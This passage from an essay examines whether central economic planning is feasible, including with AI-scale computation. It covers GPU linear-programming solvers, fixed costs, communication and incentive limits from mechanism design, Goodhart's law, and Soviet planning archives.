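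Nonzeros matter because they largely determine how long each step takes. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) spread the method over several graphics processors (GPUs) in *D-PDLP*, and estimate that the main part of a step's running time is proportional to the number of nonzeros divided by the number of GPUs. The method suits GPUs well. In *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions*, Lu and Yang (2025) found that a GPU's advantage over an ordinary processor grows with problem size for the multiplications that PDLP uses, but not for the factorisations that interior-point methods need. In *cuPDLPx*, Lu, Peng and Yang (2025) made a GPU version between 2.5 and 6.8 times faster than its predecessor on standard test sets.

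In September 2026, Deza, Dey and Van Hentenryck reported in *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale* that they had solved ten of the same eleven problems. The largest took 9.9 minutes on eight GPUs, compared with 21 hours for PDLP on ordinary processors. They also generated and solved bigger problems. The table shows three of the original eleven problems and the largest of the new ones.

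| Problem | Variables | Limits | Nonzeros | GPUs | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound on a tour of 100 million stars | 1.2 billion | 163 million | 6.3 billion | 8 | 9.9 minutes |
| Locating heat sources, easy version | 32 million | 16 million | 125 million | 8 (an older type) | 8 hours |
| Locating heat sources, hard version | 32 million | 16 million | 125 million | – | not solved |
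| Generated supply network | 13.6 billion | 2 million | 40.8 billion | 76 (mixed types) | 32 minutes |

The supply network has more variables than Shalizi's 12 billion, yet solving it took half an hour instead of the thousand years he projected. He had extrapolated from a worst-case guarantee, which was a very poor forecast for a problem like this one. In 2012 he joked that he would eagerly read a novel in which optimal planning becomes feasible in the early twenty-second century, a date that now looks much too late for the linear version of the problem.

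But the supply network is far simpler than an economy. It has 34 commodities, and nearly all its variables are amounts shipped from one of 20,000 factories to one of 20,000 warehouses. Shalizi's economy has 12 million products and would need roughly 12 billion limits, because people in each place cannot use more of a product than they make or receive. Deza and colleagues solved problems with at most 163 million limits. If making each product in each place took a hundred inputs, the table would have 1.2 trillion nonzeros, about 30 times as many as the supply network. AI companies own far more than 30 times 76 GPUs, but adding GPUs does not always save time. On a shipping problem, four GPUs took slightly longer than one to do the same 4,000 steps, because they had to exchange results.

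A problem's size is also a bad guide to how many steps it takes to solve. The supply network took 4,600 steps, while the easy heat problem took 935,040, although it has less than a three-hundredth as many nonzeros. Applegate and colleagues warn that methods of this type can be extremely slow on some problems, and do not expect them ever to fully replace older methods. Nobody has built the full table for a real economy, so nobody knows whether the number of steps would be closer to that of the supply network or the heat problem.

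In a follow-up essay, *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), Shalizi wrote that the difficulties were "about scale, not principle". His notebook *Planned Economies* (2021, last updated April 2025) still lists scale as one of the two main obstacles, along with the choice of objective. Results since then make scale look like a much less serious obstacle, though they do not remove it.

### Fixed costs

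Linear programming assumes that the first loaf takes as much labour as the thousandth. Shalizi gives the counterexample of a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk, which needs fuel and a crew even if the plane is nearly empty.

Suppose that cloth in the bread and cloth economy is again worth 2, but workers must spend 20 hours setting up a loom before they can make any, which leaves 80 hours of labour. The best plan with a loom makes 70 bread and 10 cloth, worth 230, and the best plan without one makes 75 bread, worth 225. The plan with the loom is slightly better, but the planner discovers this only by solving both versions of the problem. Ten such yes-or-no decisions produce 1,024 versions, and 300 produce more versions than there are atoms in the observable universe.

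Mathematicians call such problems non-convex, because a compromise between two workable plans may not be workable. For example, a planner can send a plane or not, but cannot send half of one. Solvers can often rule out large groups of plans at once, so they do not normally check every one, and Applegate and colleagues note that users commonly stop when a plan is within about 1% of the best. But no known method is fast on all problems of this kind. The shipping problems in the PDLP tests are simplified versions that drop the requirement for whole numbers.

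A much better reasoner would probably help, but only to a limited extent. It might find patterns in a real economy that make most of the yes-or-no decisions easy, or invent better algorithms, as people have done since 2012. However, most computer scientists believe that no fast algorithm exists for every such problem, and if they are right, even a much better reasoner could not find one. The planner would have to settle for a good plan without always knowing how far it was from the best.

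Fixed costs also weaken the connection between plans and prices. In the plan with the loom, labour and machine time still have shadow prices of 1. A unit of cloth is worth 2 and uses resources worth 2, so nothing is left to cover the 20 hours of setup. The best plan therefore includes a workshop that loses money, like the oversized power station that Lerner wanted to keep running. Markets have trouble with fixed costs too. Shalizi points out that these costs tend to produce monopolies, and that the theorems about efficient markets also assume them away.

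### Adding up a plan and choosing one

The computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell were more optimistic. In *Towards a New Socialism* (1993), they argued that modern computers could plan an economy in detail, in physical units, because each product uses only a small fraction of all the others as inputs. Almost all the entries in the table of inputs are therefore zero.

The calculation starts from the goods people are to receive and works back to the inputs needed to make them. Suppose people are to receive 100 tonnes of steel, a tonne of steel takes 0.2 tonnes of coal, and a tonne of coal takes 0.1 tonnes of steel. The 100 tonnes of steel require 20 tonnes of coal, which require 2 more tonnes of steel, which require another 0.4 tonnes of coal. The additions shrink quickly, and the totals settle at about 102 tonnes of steel and 20.4 tonnes of coal. If each of *n*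 products uses *k* inputs on average, the computing time grows like *kn* log(1/ε), where ε is the allowed error. With *k* and ε fixed, a thousand times as many products take only a thousand times as long.

Shalizi accepted this arithmetic, which mathematicians have understood since the early nineteenth century, but said that it solves an easier problem, in which the planner has already decided how much of everything people will get and picked a single way of making each product. In the first example, the planner could use it to calculate that 50 bread and 50 cloth take 100 hours of labour and 150 of machine time, but not to find out whether 50 of each is better than 75 bread. Shalizi allowed that adding up would be nearly enough if an economy could satisfy everybody's wants completely, because all the shadow prices would then be zero and the planner would only have to make sure that the economy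 produced enough.

His objection is correct, but Cockshott and Cottrell were right that sparseness matters. Because of it, each step of PDLP also takes little computation, and PDLP does choose between plans. However, PDLP may need thousands of steps or nearly a million, while the adding-up method reliably finishes in a few rounds.

*Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (Samothrakis, 2020) takes the adding-up approach further. Its planner recalculates every night, lets the inputs per unit change with the scale of production, and aims to supply necessities while leaving other goods to the market. Samothrakis found it "trivial" to plan for 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final goods on ordinary hardware, though this is less than 0.5% of Nove's 12 million products. He considers the objection about computing power settled, but not the objection that a planner cannot know what people want.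 He replies that most people have similar and fairly stable wants for things like food and electricity. This is plausible for necessities, but much less so for the rest of an economy.

A planner has also beaten a market in a simulation. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compared the two in artificial economies with 150 sectors and 140 firms. The planner estimated demand with an error of about 3%, added up the inputs required and gave priority to essential goods. In the market, firms adjusted their output and prices over ten rounds. Each system received a loss score that combined eleven kinds of failure, including unmet needs, inequality and pollution. The planner's average loss was 0.10, compared with 0.31 for the market and 0.27 for a version with extra hedging against shortages. The planner won in every economy, for every set of weights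 tested.

He then lists reasons not to take the victory at face value:

- The planner knows which inputs each sector needs. The firms do not, and they can produce without buying any inputs.
- In a typical run, 61 of the 150 sectors have no firm at all, and no firm can move into them.
- The planner has a rule that raises the supply of essential goods towards 94% of demand, and unmet demand for essentials is one of the main things the score penalises. The market has no such rule.
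- The planner's score for violating people's rights is zero by definition.
- The planner receives local information directly, although Hayek's argument is that such information is hard to centralise.
- Four of the five types of economy in the final test had already appeared in the earlier runs.

The second point alone could explain much of the gap, since a market with no sellers in two fifths of its sectors is bound to leave needs unmet. The experiment also gives little evidence about whether a planner could calculate the best plan, because its planner never looks for one and only does the same kind of adding up as Cockshott and Cottrell, with a few extra rules. Fernández Salguero concludes that "computation is not the binding constraint", partly because his computer solved a table of 2,600 sectors in a hundredth of a second, but solving that table is the easy part of planning.

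### Break-even prices in an automated economy

In *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (McAllester, 2026), the computer scientist David McAllester uses Kantorovich's mathematics to argue that the best central plan would look like a market even if machines did all the work, including the management.

He describes the economy as a set of processes, each of which turns some goods into others. The objective is the total value of what people consume, at the prices they are willing to pay. Goods such as engines, which go only into making other goods, have no consumer price. McAllester shows that no small change can improve a plan exactly when there are shadow prices for these goods at which every running process *k* satisfies

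$$\sum_i (p_i + \lambda_i)(\text{Out}_{k,i} - \text{In}_{k,i}) = 0$$

and no idle process could make a profit. Here *p* stands for consumer prices and λ for shadow prices, while Out and In are the amounts of good *i* that the process makes and uses. In other words, every process that is running breaks even.

The first bread and cloth economy fits this description if robots supply the labour. With both resources priced at 1, bread is worth 3 and cloth is worth 2, and each uses resources worth the same amount. When cloth is worth only 1.4, robot labour is free and machine time costs 1.5. Bread still breaks even, but each unit of cloth would lose 0.1, so cloth production stops. Neither a planner with a perfect plan nor competing profit-seekers facing these prices would have any reason to change anything. McAllester concludes that central optimisation is essentially equivalent to a free market.

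This is true only once the economy has reached the best plan. At prices of 1 and 1, a bakery breaks even whether it makes 10 loaves or 60, so the prices alone do not determine that it should make 50. A solver, a planning board or trade between firms still has to find the right quantities and prices. The result also requires processes that scale up in proportion, and the loom does not because it has a set-up cost. McAllester acknowledges that real processes are not linear and that he describes only the end state, not how to reach it.

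McAllester's model keeps one real market, for consumer goods, and takes the planner's weights from its prices. The planner then doesn't have to decide how much cloth is worth, but rich people have more influence over production than poor people. He suggests that prices would better reflect what people value if everyone had the same basic income. He also assumes that the planner knows how much each process uses and makes, whereas a real planner would have to get those amounts from whoever runs the process.

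## What would people have to tell a planner, and would they tell the truth?

Bakers know how much machine time a batch of bread takes, and their customers know how much they want the bread. A planner that asks them must consider how much they would need to report and whether they would tell the truth. The simplest case to start with is one in which everyone tells the truth.

### How long is a conversation?

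Computer scientists measure the length of a conversation by counting the bits that people send in the worst case. One bit answers one yes-or-no question, so identifying one of four numbers takes two bits. The following example adapts one from Segal's *Communication in Economic Mechanisms* to clinics. A planner has one spare generator, and clinics A and B each value it at 0, 1, 2 or 3. Each clinic knows only its own value.

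- If both clinics report their values, they send 4 bits.
- If A reports its value and B then announces who gets the generator, they send 3.
- A can also say just "low" (0 or 1) or "high" (2 or 3). After "low", B takes the generator unless its own value is 0. After "high", B takes it only if its value is 3. They send 2 bits.

All three procedures give the generator to a clinic that values it most. One bit of communication is not enough, because one of the clinics would send nothing. In the shortest procedure, B makes the decision and the planner only learns the result.

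Hayek admired market prices for conveying so much information so briefly. In the 1970s Leonid Hurwicz, Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter formalized this idea by imagining an oracle who already knows what everybody wants. The oracle has to prove to an outsider that a plan is efficient, meaning that nobody could gain from changing it unless somebody else lost. It makes one public announcement, which each person accepts or rejects knowing only their own wants. It could, for example, announce a list of prices and what each person buys. Each person can check whether they would buy exactly what is listed for them at those prices, and if everyone would, the plan is efficient.

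Hurwicz, Mount and Reiter showed that in convex economies, which have no fixed costs or similar lumps, no other well-behaved procedure can prove that an allocation is efficient with fewer numbers than the market uses. James Jordan later showed that the market is the only well-behaved procedure that uses so few numbers and leaves nobody worse off than if they had stayed out. The same minimum applies to real conversations, because the oracle could read out the transcript of any conversation as its proof.

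### A billion prices

The clinics' messages imply a price, although neither clinic mentioned one. If A says "low" and B takes the generator, A's value is at most 1 and B's is at least 1. At a price of 1, B would be willing to buy the generator and A to go without it. Nisan and Segal (2006) proved in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* that any procedure sure to find the plan with the highest total value must also reveal prices at which each participant would choose what the plan gives them.

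1. When the conversation ends, what each person has said still fits several possible sets of wants.
2. Any combination of these wants could be the true one, so the chosen plan has to be the best for all of them.
3. For each rival plan, take the most that each person could gain by switching to it, given what they have said. These gains cannot add up to more than zero, or the rival plan would sometimes be better.
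4. Charge each person that amount for switching. Nobody then wants to switch, and no rival plan would bring in more money.

The problem is the number of prices. Suppose a planner must divide a scanner and a van between A and B. A values the scanner at 3, the van at 1 and the pair at 10, because a van with a scanner can visit villages. B values the scanner at 9, the van at 7 and the pair at 10. Every way of dividing the two items is then worth exactly 10. Giving A the scanner and B the van would become the best plan if A valued the scanner slightly more, and the worst if A valued it slightly less. A rough idea of A's values is therefore not enough to find the best plan.

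Nisan and Segal showed that every possible A has an awkward partner like this. The two clinics may therefore have to send at least as many numbers as there are in A's full list, which has one value for each bundle of items. With *L* different items that makes

$$2^L - 1$$

numbers, which is 3 for two items, 1,023 for ten and more than a billion for thirty.

The bound holds even when everyone is honest, and it doesn't depend on the planner's intelligence. It measures how much people must communicate before anyone could be sure of the answer, and it applies even to the all-knowing oracle. A superhuman reasoner needs the same messages as an ordinary clerk who starts with the same knowledge of what people want.

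Accepting a less than optimal plan does not always make the communication manageable. With two bidders, selling everything as one lot to the higher bidder guarantees at least half of the best possible total value. Nisan and Segal calculated that improving on this guarantee with 40 items takes at least 16 gigabytes of messages, or 164 years of continuous typing. Computers can exchange 16 gigabytes in minutes, but no human could work out all the answers. With 100 items, the same formula gives about 10<sup>29</sup> bits, too many for any machine.

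### Asking fewer questions

These bounds describe the worst case, in which people's preferences could follow any pattern. Real preferences are usually more regular. Suppose two districts are sharing 1,000 identical hospital beds. Finding the exact best split can take 1,000 numbers, one for each quantity of beds. But each district could instead report its value for all the beds, and then how many beds it needs to get 1% of that value, 2%, and so on. That takes about 100 numbers, and the resulting plan loses at most 2% of the best total. With a million beds it would still take about 100 numbers, each 20 bits long instead of 10. For a fixed error, the amount of communication grows only with the logarithm of the number of beds.

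Some other problems also require little communication. When items are substitutes and nobody needs particular combinations, one price per item is enough. *The communication requirements of social choice rules and supporting budget sets* (Segal, 2007) found that assigning workers to employers can also take little communication if the aim is a stable match, in which no worker and employer would both prefer each other to their current matches. Under suitable conditions, a procedure in which one side makes offers and the other provisionally accepts the best one requires exponentially less communication than reporting full lists of preferences.

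Nisan and Segal concluded that planners can avoid enormous amounts of communication only if they know in advance what kinds of preferences people have. A better reasoner could avoid many questions this way. For example, if it knows that a scanner is useless without a trained operator, it doesn't need to ask about scanners on their own.

Soumalias, Heiss and colleagues tested this idea in *Prices, Bids, Values* (2024) on simulated auctions of radio spectrum, the frequencies that governments license to phone companies. Their software trains a neural network on each bidder's answers and uses it to choose the next question. After 100 questions per bidder, the auction lost 4.8% of the possible value in a simulation of Canada's 2014 auction, compared with 7.5% for the format that governments commonly use. It lost almost nothing in three simpler simulations. These results do not contradict the bound,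 because the simulated bidders' preferences had patterns that a network could learn.

Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025) used language models to question bidders about what they wanted in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*. A shopper who says he only likes red fruit, for example, tells the assistant something about every bundle of apples, bananas and strawberries. Their most efficient assistant needed up to five times fewer questions than a standard method to get close to the best result. Other language models simulated the bidders, though, and these had no incentive to lie.

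### The piano that Erika doesn't sell

People often have a reason to lie. The owner of the riverside land in the hospital example would gain by naming an inflated price. Economists call a rule incentive-compatible if each person does best by reporting the truth. Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson won the 2007 Nobel Prize in economics for studying such rules, and the prize's *Popular information* (2007) illustrates the problem with a piano that Erika might sell to Peter.

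Each of them writes down a price, and if Peter's is higher, they trade at the price halfway between the two. Erika can do better by writing down a little more than the piano is worth to her, because she loses only sales that would have earned her next to nothing and gets a higher price in all the others. Peter writes down a little less than it is worth to him for the same reason.

Suppose the piano is worth between £0 and £1,000 to each of them, with every amount equally likely, and that neither knows the other's value. In the best outcome that self-interested bidding can produce, Erika asks for two thirds of her value plus £250, and Peter offers two thirds of his plus £83. If the piano is worth £400 to her and £600 to him, she asks for £517 and he offers £483. They don't trade, although a sale would have made them a total of £200 better off. They trade only if Peter values the piano at least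 £250 more than Erika does.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no rule can do better, as long as both are free to refuse and nobody else puts in money. Allocative efficiency is the share of all possible gains from trade that a market or plan achieves. Measuring the gap *g* between the two values in thousands of pounds, so that small gaps are likelier than large ones in proportion to 1 − *g*, the best rule achieves

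$$\frac{\int_{1/4}^{1} g(1-g)\,dg}{\int_{0}^{1} g(1-g)\,dg} = \frac{9/64}{1/6} = \frac{27}{32} \approx 84\%$$

Only 56% of the worthwhile sales go through, but the lost ones are those that mattered least.

The reason is that honesty must be at least as profitable as lying. A Peter who values the piano at £600 could always behave like one who values it at £590, and he would gain £10 more than that Peter whenever he bought it. An incentive-compatible rule must therefore leave him better off than the £590 Peter by about that much. If the rule also makes every worthwhile sale, these differences add up to an average profit of £167 for Peter, and the same for Erika. But the average gain from trade, counting the pairs who have no reason to trade, is only £167 for both of them together, so somebody else would have to pay the other £167.

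Even a brilliant mediator could not escape this limit. Whatever procedure the mediator invents, Erika and Peter will act in their own interest. The mediator could get the same result by asking for their values and then making the moves they would have made, which leaves them no reason to lie. The limit on procedures that get honest answers therefore applies to every procedure.

Better information would help, however. If a planner could establish that Erika would accept £450 and that Peter would pay £550, a fixed price of £500 would always work. Competition helps too, and *Efficient Bilateral Trade* lists results in which trade approaches full efficiency as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow. Governments can also force people to take part. Myerson and Satterthwaite mention an earlier scheme under which people tell the truth, every worthwhile trade happens and no subsidy is needed, but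 some people, perhaps including the landowner, expect to lose by taking part.

### Charging people for the difference they make

William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves found a general way to make telling the truth in each person's interest, called the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism. The planner asks everyone how much each option is worth to them and picks the option with the highest total. It then charges each person for the value that others lose because of that person's answer. Suppose three districts disagree about where to put the hospital.

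| District | Prefers | By (£ million) | Result without its answer | Charge (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | central site | 50 | riverside wins by 30 | 30 |
| West | central site | 30 | riverside wins by 10 | 10 |
| East | riverside site | 60 | central still wins | 0 |

The central site wins 80 to 60. If East exaggerates and claims 90, it gets the riverside site and gains 60, but has to pay the 80 that the others lose. North cannot cut its bill by understating its preference, unless it understates so much that it loses the site.

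The mechanism has several problems. The £40 million has to go somewhere else, because districts that expected a refund based on their answers would change their answers. In other cases the planner has to put money in. If Peter values the piano at £600 and Erika at £400, VCG charges him £400 and pays her £600. On average the planner has to add £167, the same figure that Myerson and Satterthwaite calculated. Districts can also collude. If North and West both claim a preference worth £100 million, neither changes the result alone, so neither pays anything. And because the totals are in pounds, rich districts have more say than poor ones. A better reasoner could calculate the charges faster and might catch some of the collusion, but it would still face the deficits and the inequality.

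Giving people a reason to be honest can also require more communication. *Separating the Communication Complexity of Truthful and Non-Truthful Combinatorial Auctions* (Assadi, Khandeparkar and colleagues, 2020) studied two buyers whose preferences belong to a certain broad class. If the buyers are honest, a manageable amount of communication can guarantee 75% of the best possible total value. Any rule that also makes honesty their best policy needs exponentially more communication to guarantee more than about 74.6%. The gap is small, but it proves that a planner cannot always make honesty the best policy without needing more communication or accepting a worse guarantee. *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* (2024) found such gaps with more than two bidders.

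### Votes

Charging citizens for their opinions is often unacceptable, and without payments it is harder to get honest answers. Suppose three councillors vote on three sites, the airport, the bridge and the centre, and break ties alphabetically. One votes for the airport and another for the bridge. The third likes the centre best and the airport least. An honest vote for the centre would create a three-way tie and the airport would win, so she votes for the bridge.

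The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973) that this problem extends beyond any one voting system, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite reached the same result independently. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, state the result as follows. If a rule picks one winner from three or more options without using chance, and voters can have any preferences, then either one fixed voter always gets her way, some option can never win, or somebody will sometimes gain by misreporting her preferences.

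If a planner asks citizens to rank three sites and applies a fixed formula to their answers, it is holding an election, however sophisticated the formula. The theorem therefore applies to an AI planner as well as to a town clerk.

A planner who knows enough about what people could want can sometimes get honest answers. When the options lie along a line, such as the size of a budget, and everyone prefers options closer to their favourite, the planner can choose the middle favourite. If three councillors want to spend 10, 20 and 60 million, they get 20, and the one who wants 60 cannot raise it by asking for 100. Drawing one voter at random and following her wishes also gives nobody a reason to lie, though few people would want to choose a hospital site that way.

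Some computer scientists have hoped that lying would be too difficult to be worthwhile. Under the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, finding a useful lie is, in the worst case, as hard as planning with fixed costs. But typical cases may be much easier, and a voter with a very capable AI adviser would often find a useful lie. More intelligence could make the planner's job harder here, because voters can use it too.

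### Why factories hide what they can do

A planner who deals with the same people every year can learn from their results, but they know this and so have a reason to hold back. Suppose a factory could make 120 tonnes, its target is 100, and its manager earns a bonus whenever it meets the target. If he makes 120, the planner sets next year's target at 120, and he will lose the bonus whenever a machine breaks. If he makes 101, next year's target is 101, and he has 19 tonnes of spare capacity. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, called basing targets on past performance "an almost universal feature of economic planning". Economists call the resulting slack the ratchet effect, after the tool that turns only one way.

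The encyclopedia entry *Ratchet Effect* reports that Soviet managers tended to avoid beating their targets. The evidence is mixed. The economist David Granick argued from Soviet statistics that planners did not raise targets in response to good results, but *The ministry, plan changes, and the ratchet in planning* replied with East German data showing that they partly did. In *The Ratchet*, Keren, Miller and Thornton calculated that a bonus-seeking manager typically, but not always, produces below capacity. *The Ratchet Effect* (2022) pointed out that some earlier tests could detect the effect where none existed.

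The planner could promise not to raise the target for, say, five years, but the manager would have to believe the promise. Laffont and Tirole (1988) studied what happens when those in charge remain free to exploit what the other side reveals. Keeping such a promise depends more on laws and reputation than on intelligence. A planner that could read the factory's capacity off its electricity meter would not need the promise. If the meter gave only hints, a planner skilled at interpreting them would also give the manager a reason to run the machines idle to mislead it.

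### Watching people instead of asking

Since asking is slow and people sometimes lie, a planner might prefer to watch what they do. The city can use water bills to correct its population register as long as nobody in the eastern district knows about it. If the city announces that it will place hospitals according to water use, some residents will leave their taps running to make their district look more populous.

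In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart warned in a discussion of monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. People now call this Goodhart's law. In the 2000s, for example, England set a four-hour limit on waits in emergency departments, and some hospitals kept patients outside in ambulances until staff could see them within the limit.

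In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas made a related argument, now called the Lucas critique, that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another because people adjust to the change. For example, economists had found that unemployment was low when inflation was high, and some hoped governments could reduce unemployment by allowing more inflation. But if firms hire more people because they mistake a general rise in prices for extra demand, they will stop making that mistake once high inflation becomes normal. Lucas wanted economists to model people's underlying goals and work out how they would respond to a new policy. A better reasoner should be better at this, although the people it models may also have AI systems advising them.

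What people buy is harder to fake than what they say, since buying the wrong thing costs money, but purchases can leave out what a planner needs to know. Suppose clinic A would pay 10 for two ventilators and 4 for just one. It buys two at any price up to 5 each and none above that, and it would do the same if one ventilator were worth only 2 to it. Now suppose there are only two ventilators, and clinic B needs one and would pay 7 for it. If one ventilator is worth 4 to A, each clinic should get one, for a total value of 11. If it is worth 2, A should get both, for a total of 10. The planner could learn which is true from one honest answer by A, but not from any record of what A buys at any price per ventilator.

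Soumalias and colleagues proved that in some auctions, knowing what bidders would choose at every possible set of item prices is not enough to guarantee much more than half of the possible value. Their software therefore starts by observing bidders' choices and later switches to asking for their values.

### Betting on the neighbours

A planner who knows how people's information is related can sometimes get the truth out of them without paying extra for it. Cremer and McLean (1988) showed in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* that a seller with this knowledge about its bidders can sometimes earn as much as if it knew exactly what each would pay.

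The same trick works for a city buying land. Suppose a plot is worth either 100 or 200 to its owner, and four times out of five the neighbour's plot is worth the same. If the city pays what owners ask, an owner whose plot is worth 100 will say 200. So the city adds a bet to the higher claim. An owner who says 200 gets an extra 40 if the neighbour also says 200, and pays back 160 if the neighbour says 100.

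- For an honest owner with a plot worth 200, the bet is fair: 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 160 = 0.
- For an owner who is lying, it costs 120 on average: 0.2 × 40 − 0.8 × 160 = −120. That is more than the 100 gained by lying.

If the neighbours are honest, each owner does best by being honest too. On average, the city then pays owners exactly what their land is worth to them, so they gain nothing from their private information.

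A better reasoner could use this scheme more effectively because it would be better at finding such correlations. It would not need to know them perfectly, since *Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (2014) found that a modest number of samples is enough. But the scheme is fragile because one honest owner in five gets only 40 for land worth 200. According to *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003), earlier work had shown that the result fails if people dislike risk or cannot pay large losses. *Optimal Pricing with Unreliable Signals* (2026) notes that full extraction is generally impossible if nobody may end up with a loss after the fact.

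The bets have to be much larger when the correlation is weak. If neighbouring plots match only 55% of the time, the city has to pay an owner 450 when the two reports match and charge 550 when they don't, just to deter a lie that would gain 100. Two neighbours who both own cheap plots could also agree to say 200, and collect 240 each.

*On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design* (Heifetz and Neeman 2006) shows that the bets work only if owners who value their land differently also have different expectations about their neighbours. Suppose one owner would sell for 100, and another wants 200 for an identical plot because her parents are buried there. If both have the same expectations about their neighbours, the planner cannot use bets on the neighbours to tell them apart.

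### Radio spectrum and kidneys

Economists have used this theory to design institutions such as the combinatorial clock auction, which raised over $20 billion for governments between 2012 and 2014, according to Soumalias and colleagues. The auctioneer announces prices for spectrum licences, bidders say which bundle they want, and prices rise until demand no longer exceeds supply. Bidders can then name values for further bundles. Bidders can sometimes do better by being dishonest, and large auctions can take over 100 rounds. Some auctioneers shorten them by raising prices faster, which makes the allocation less efficient.

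In 2016 and 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission ran a more ambitious auction, which bought broadcasting rights from television stations and sold the spectrum to mobile companies for nearly $20 billion. Ilya Segal, who had helped prove how long such conversations can get, worked on the design with the economist Paul Milgrom. Each station heard a falling price and only had to say whether it would still sell. It had no reason to lie, because its answer decided whether it stayed in the auction, not what it was paid. Computers did the difficult part, repeatedly checking whether the stations that had dropped out could still fit into the remaining channels without interference.

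Kidney exchange works without payments. Many patients have a relative willing to give them a kidney who is not a medical match. Alvin Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver designed procedures for swapping donors among these patients, and software now finds the swaps. Blood tests provide most of the information the software uses, so patients have little to lie about.

Hospitals do have a reason to withhold some of their pairs. Suppose pairs 1 and 2, at the same hospital, could swap with each other. If the hospital enters them in the national programme, pair 1 could swap with pair 3 and pair 2 with pair 4, so that four patients would get kidneys instead of two. But the programme might instead find a better plan that leaves out one of the hospital's own patients. Some hospitals therefore do the easy swaps themselves and enter only the patients who are hard to match. Cleverer matching software can't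 use pairs that hospitals don't enter. The programme might persuade hospitals to enter them by guaranteeing that they will never lose transplants by taking part, but this occasionally means turning down the plan that would save the most lives.

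## What happened when governments and firms tried to plan?

Kidney exchanges plan one kind of trade, but from the late 1920s the Soviet government tried to plan almost everything the country made, and several other states later copied its system. Historians know much about how this worked in practice because the Soviet state and party archives for the Stalin years opened in the early 1990s.

### Balancing steel and coal by hand

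The State Planning Committee, or Gosplan, used a method called material balances. For each important product, planners listed where the coming year's supply would come from and who would use it. If uses exceeded supply, they raised the producers' targets or cut the users' allocations. According to the encyclopedia entry *Material Balances*, planners sorted goods into high, medium and low priority and sent provisional targets, called control figures, down the hierarchy.

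Soviet planners balanced supply and demand for few goods. *Allocation under Dictatorship* (Gregory and Harrison 2005), a survey of research in the Soviet archives, reports that the most comprehensive balances in the early 1930s covered 30 raw materials, eight sources of energy and four types of machinery. By 1973 Gosplan balanced 1,943 items, which accounted for about 70% of industrial production but were a tiny fraction of the 12 million products that Nove counted.

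*Optimizing things in the USSR* (Said, 2016), a blog post that draws on two books about Soviet planning, describes three shortcuts that planners took because they calculated by hand. They left most goods out of their plans, so a factory could stand idle for months waiting for a part that nobody had planned. They also lumped goods together. Steel tubes come in thousands of types, but planners counted them in tonnes, so factories made thick tubes, which were easier to produce, and thin ones were always scarce. Finally, they traced the effects of a change only one step back. In the earlier example of steel and coal, they would order the extra 20 tonnes of coal but not the 2 tonnes of steel the mines needed to dig it.

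A computer can easily trace such chains to the end, and a planner with enough computing power could give every type of tube its own target, so better calculation would have helped here. Soviet economists got to try it in the late 1960s, when they used Kantorovich's linear programming to divide orders for 10,000 steel products from 60,000 customers among 500 producers. Said reports modest gains. But in the cement industry, officials kept open works that the economists' solution would have closed, because closing them was politically awkward. The economists also had to use product values that administrators had set without any clear principle.

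### Late plans and padded requests

The official timetable for a Soviet annual plan was orderly. *Soviet Planning Archives* (Markevich and Gregory, 2003) reconstructs the actual timetable from the 1930s files of the ministries of heavy and light industry.

1. In June and July the political leaders and Gosplan set a few national control figures.
2. In the autumn Gosplan worked out figures for each ministry, and each ministry divided its targets among its branches.
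3. Until December, everyone bargained over targets and supplies.
4. The government approved the national plan around New Year, when the plan was due to start.
5. Factories received their "final" plans in March or later.

In 1937 most Soviet metal works didn't get their plans until August or September. Until then they worked from provisional agreements, which almost any superior could change. The minister of the aviation industry complained in 1946, "It is better to have one plan than to change it twenty times."

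The bargaining also distorted the information planners received. Factories asked for more than they needed because they expected cuts. In 1937 the minister of heavy industry was dismayed to learn that his factories had met their targets for years with only 40% to 50% of the supplies they had requested. His head of supply explained that he allocated supplies "on the basis of feel" and might give one branch 100 units and another 90, then swap the amounts the next quarter to see what happened.

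A much better reasoner would have planned better, because it could have used the same records to estimate what each factory really needed and redrawn the plan in minutes after each change. But the factories would have kept trying to mislead it, and it would still have had to work for Stalin. He purged Gosplan in 1929 after its specialists argued for realistic targets. He also kept the right to override any plan, and the many requests that resulted gave him 1,700 hours of official meetings in 1934. Gregory and Harrison describe a study of requests for vehicles from the government's reserve in 1932 and 1933. Having a political patron made approval more likely, while economic arguments made no measurable difference.

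There is little sign that the Soviet planners themselves were incompetent. Kushnirsky (1982), who worked with many of them before he emigrated, considered most of them well qualified.

### Why there was always too little

Shortages persisted long after Stalin. In 1980 the Hungarian economist János Kornai traced them to the "soft budget constraint", his term for the state covering a firm's losses. A private baker who buys an oven she does not need loses her own money. A state factory loses nothing by ordering a spare machine, so its managers always want more. If ten factories each need ten lorries but order twenty, a plant that makes 100 lorries has met every real need but still has 100 unfilled orders. Making more lorries will not end the shortage if the factories then order more.

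Gregory and Harrison found that producers pushed relentlessly for higher official prices. This is evidence against the suspicion of some economists that officials created shortages on purpose to collect bribes, because low official prices would have left more room for a bribe. The archives fit Kornai's account better. In the 1920s the government began covering producers' losses to build up industry and the army, and it soon gave up trying to stop.

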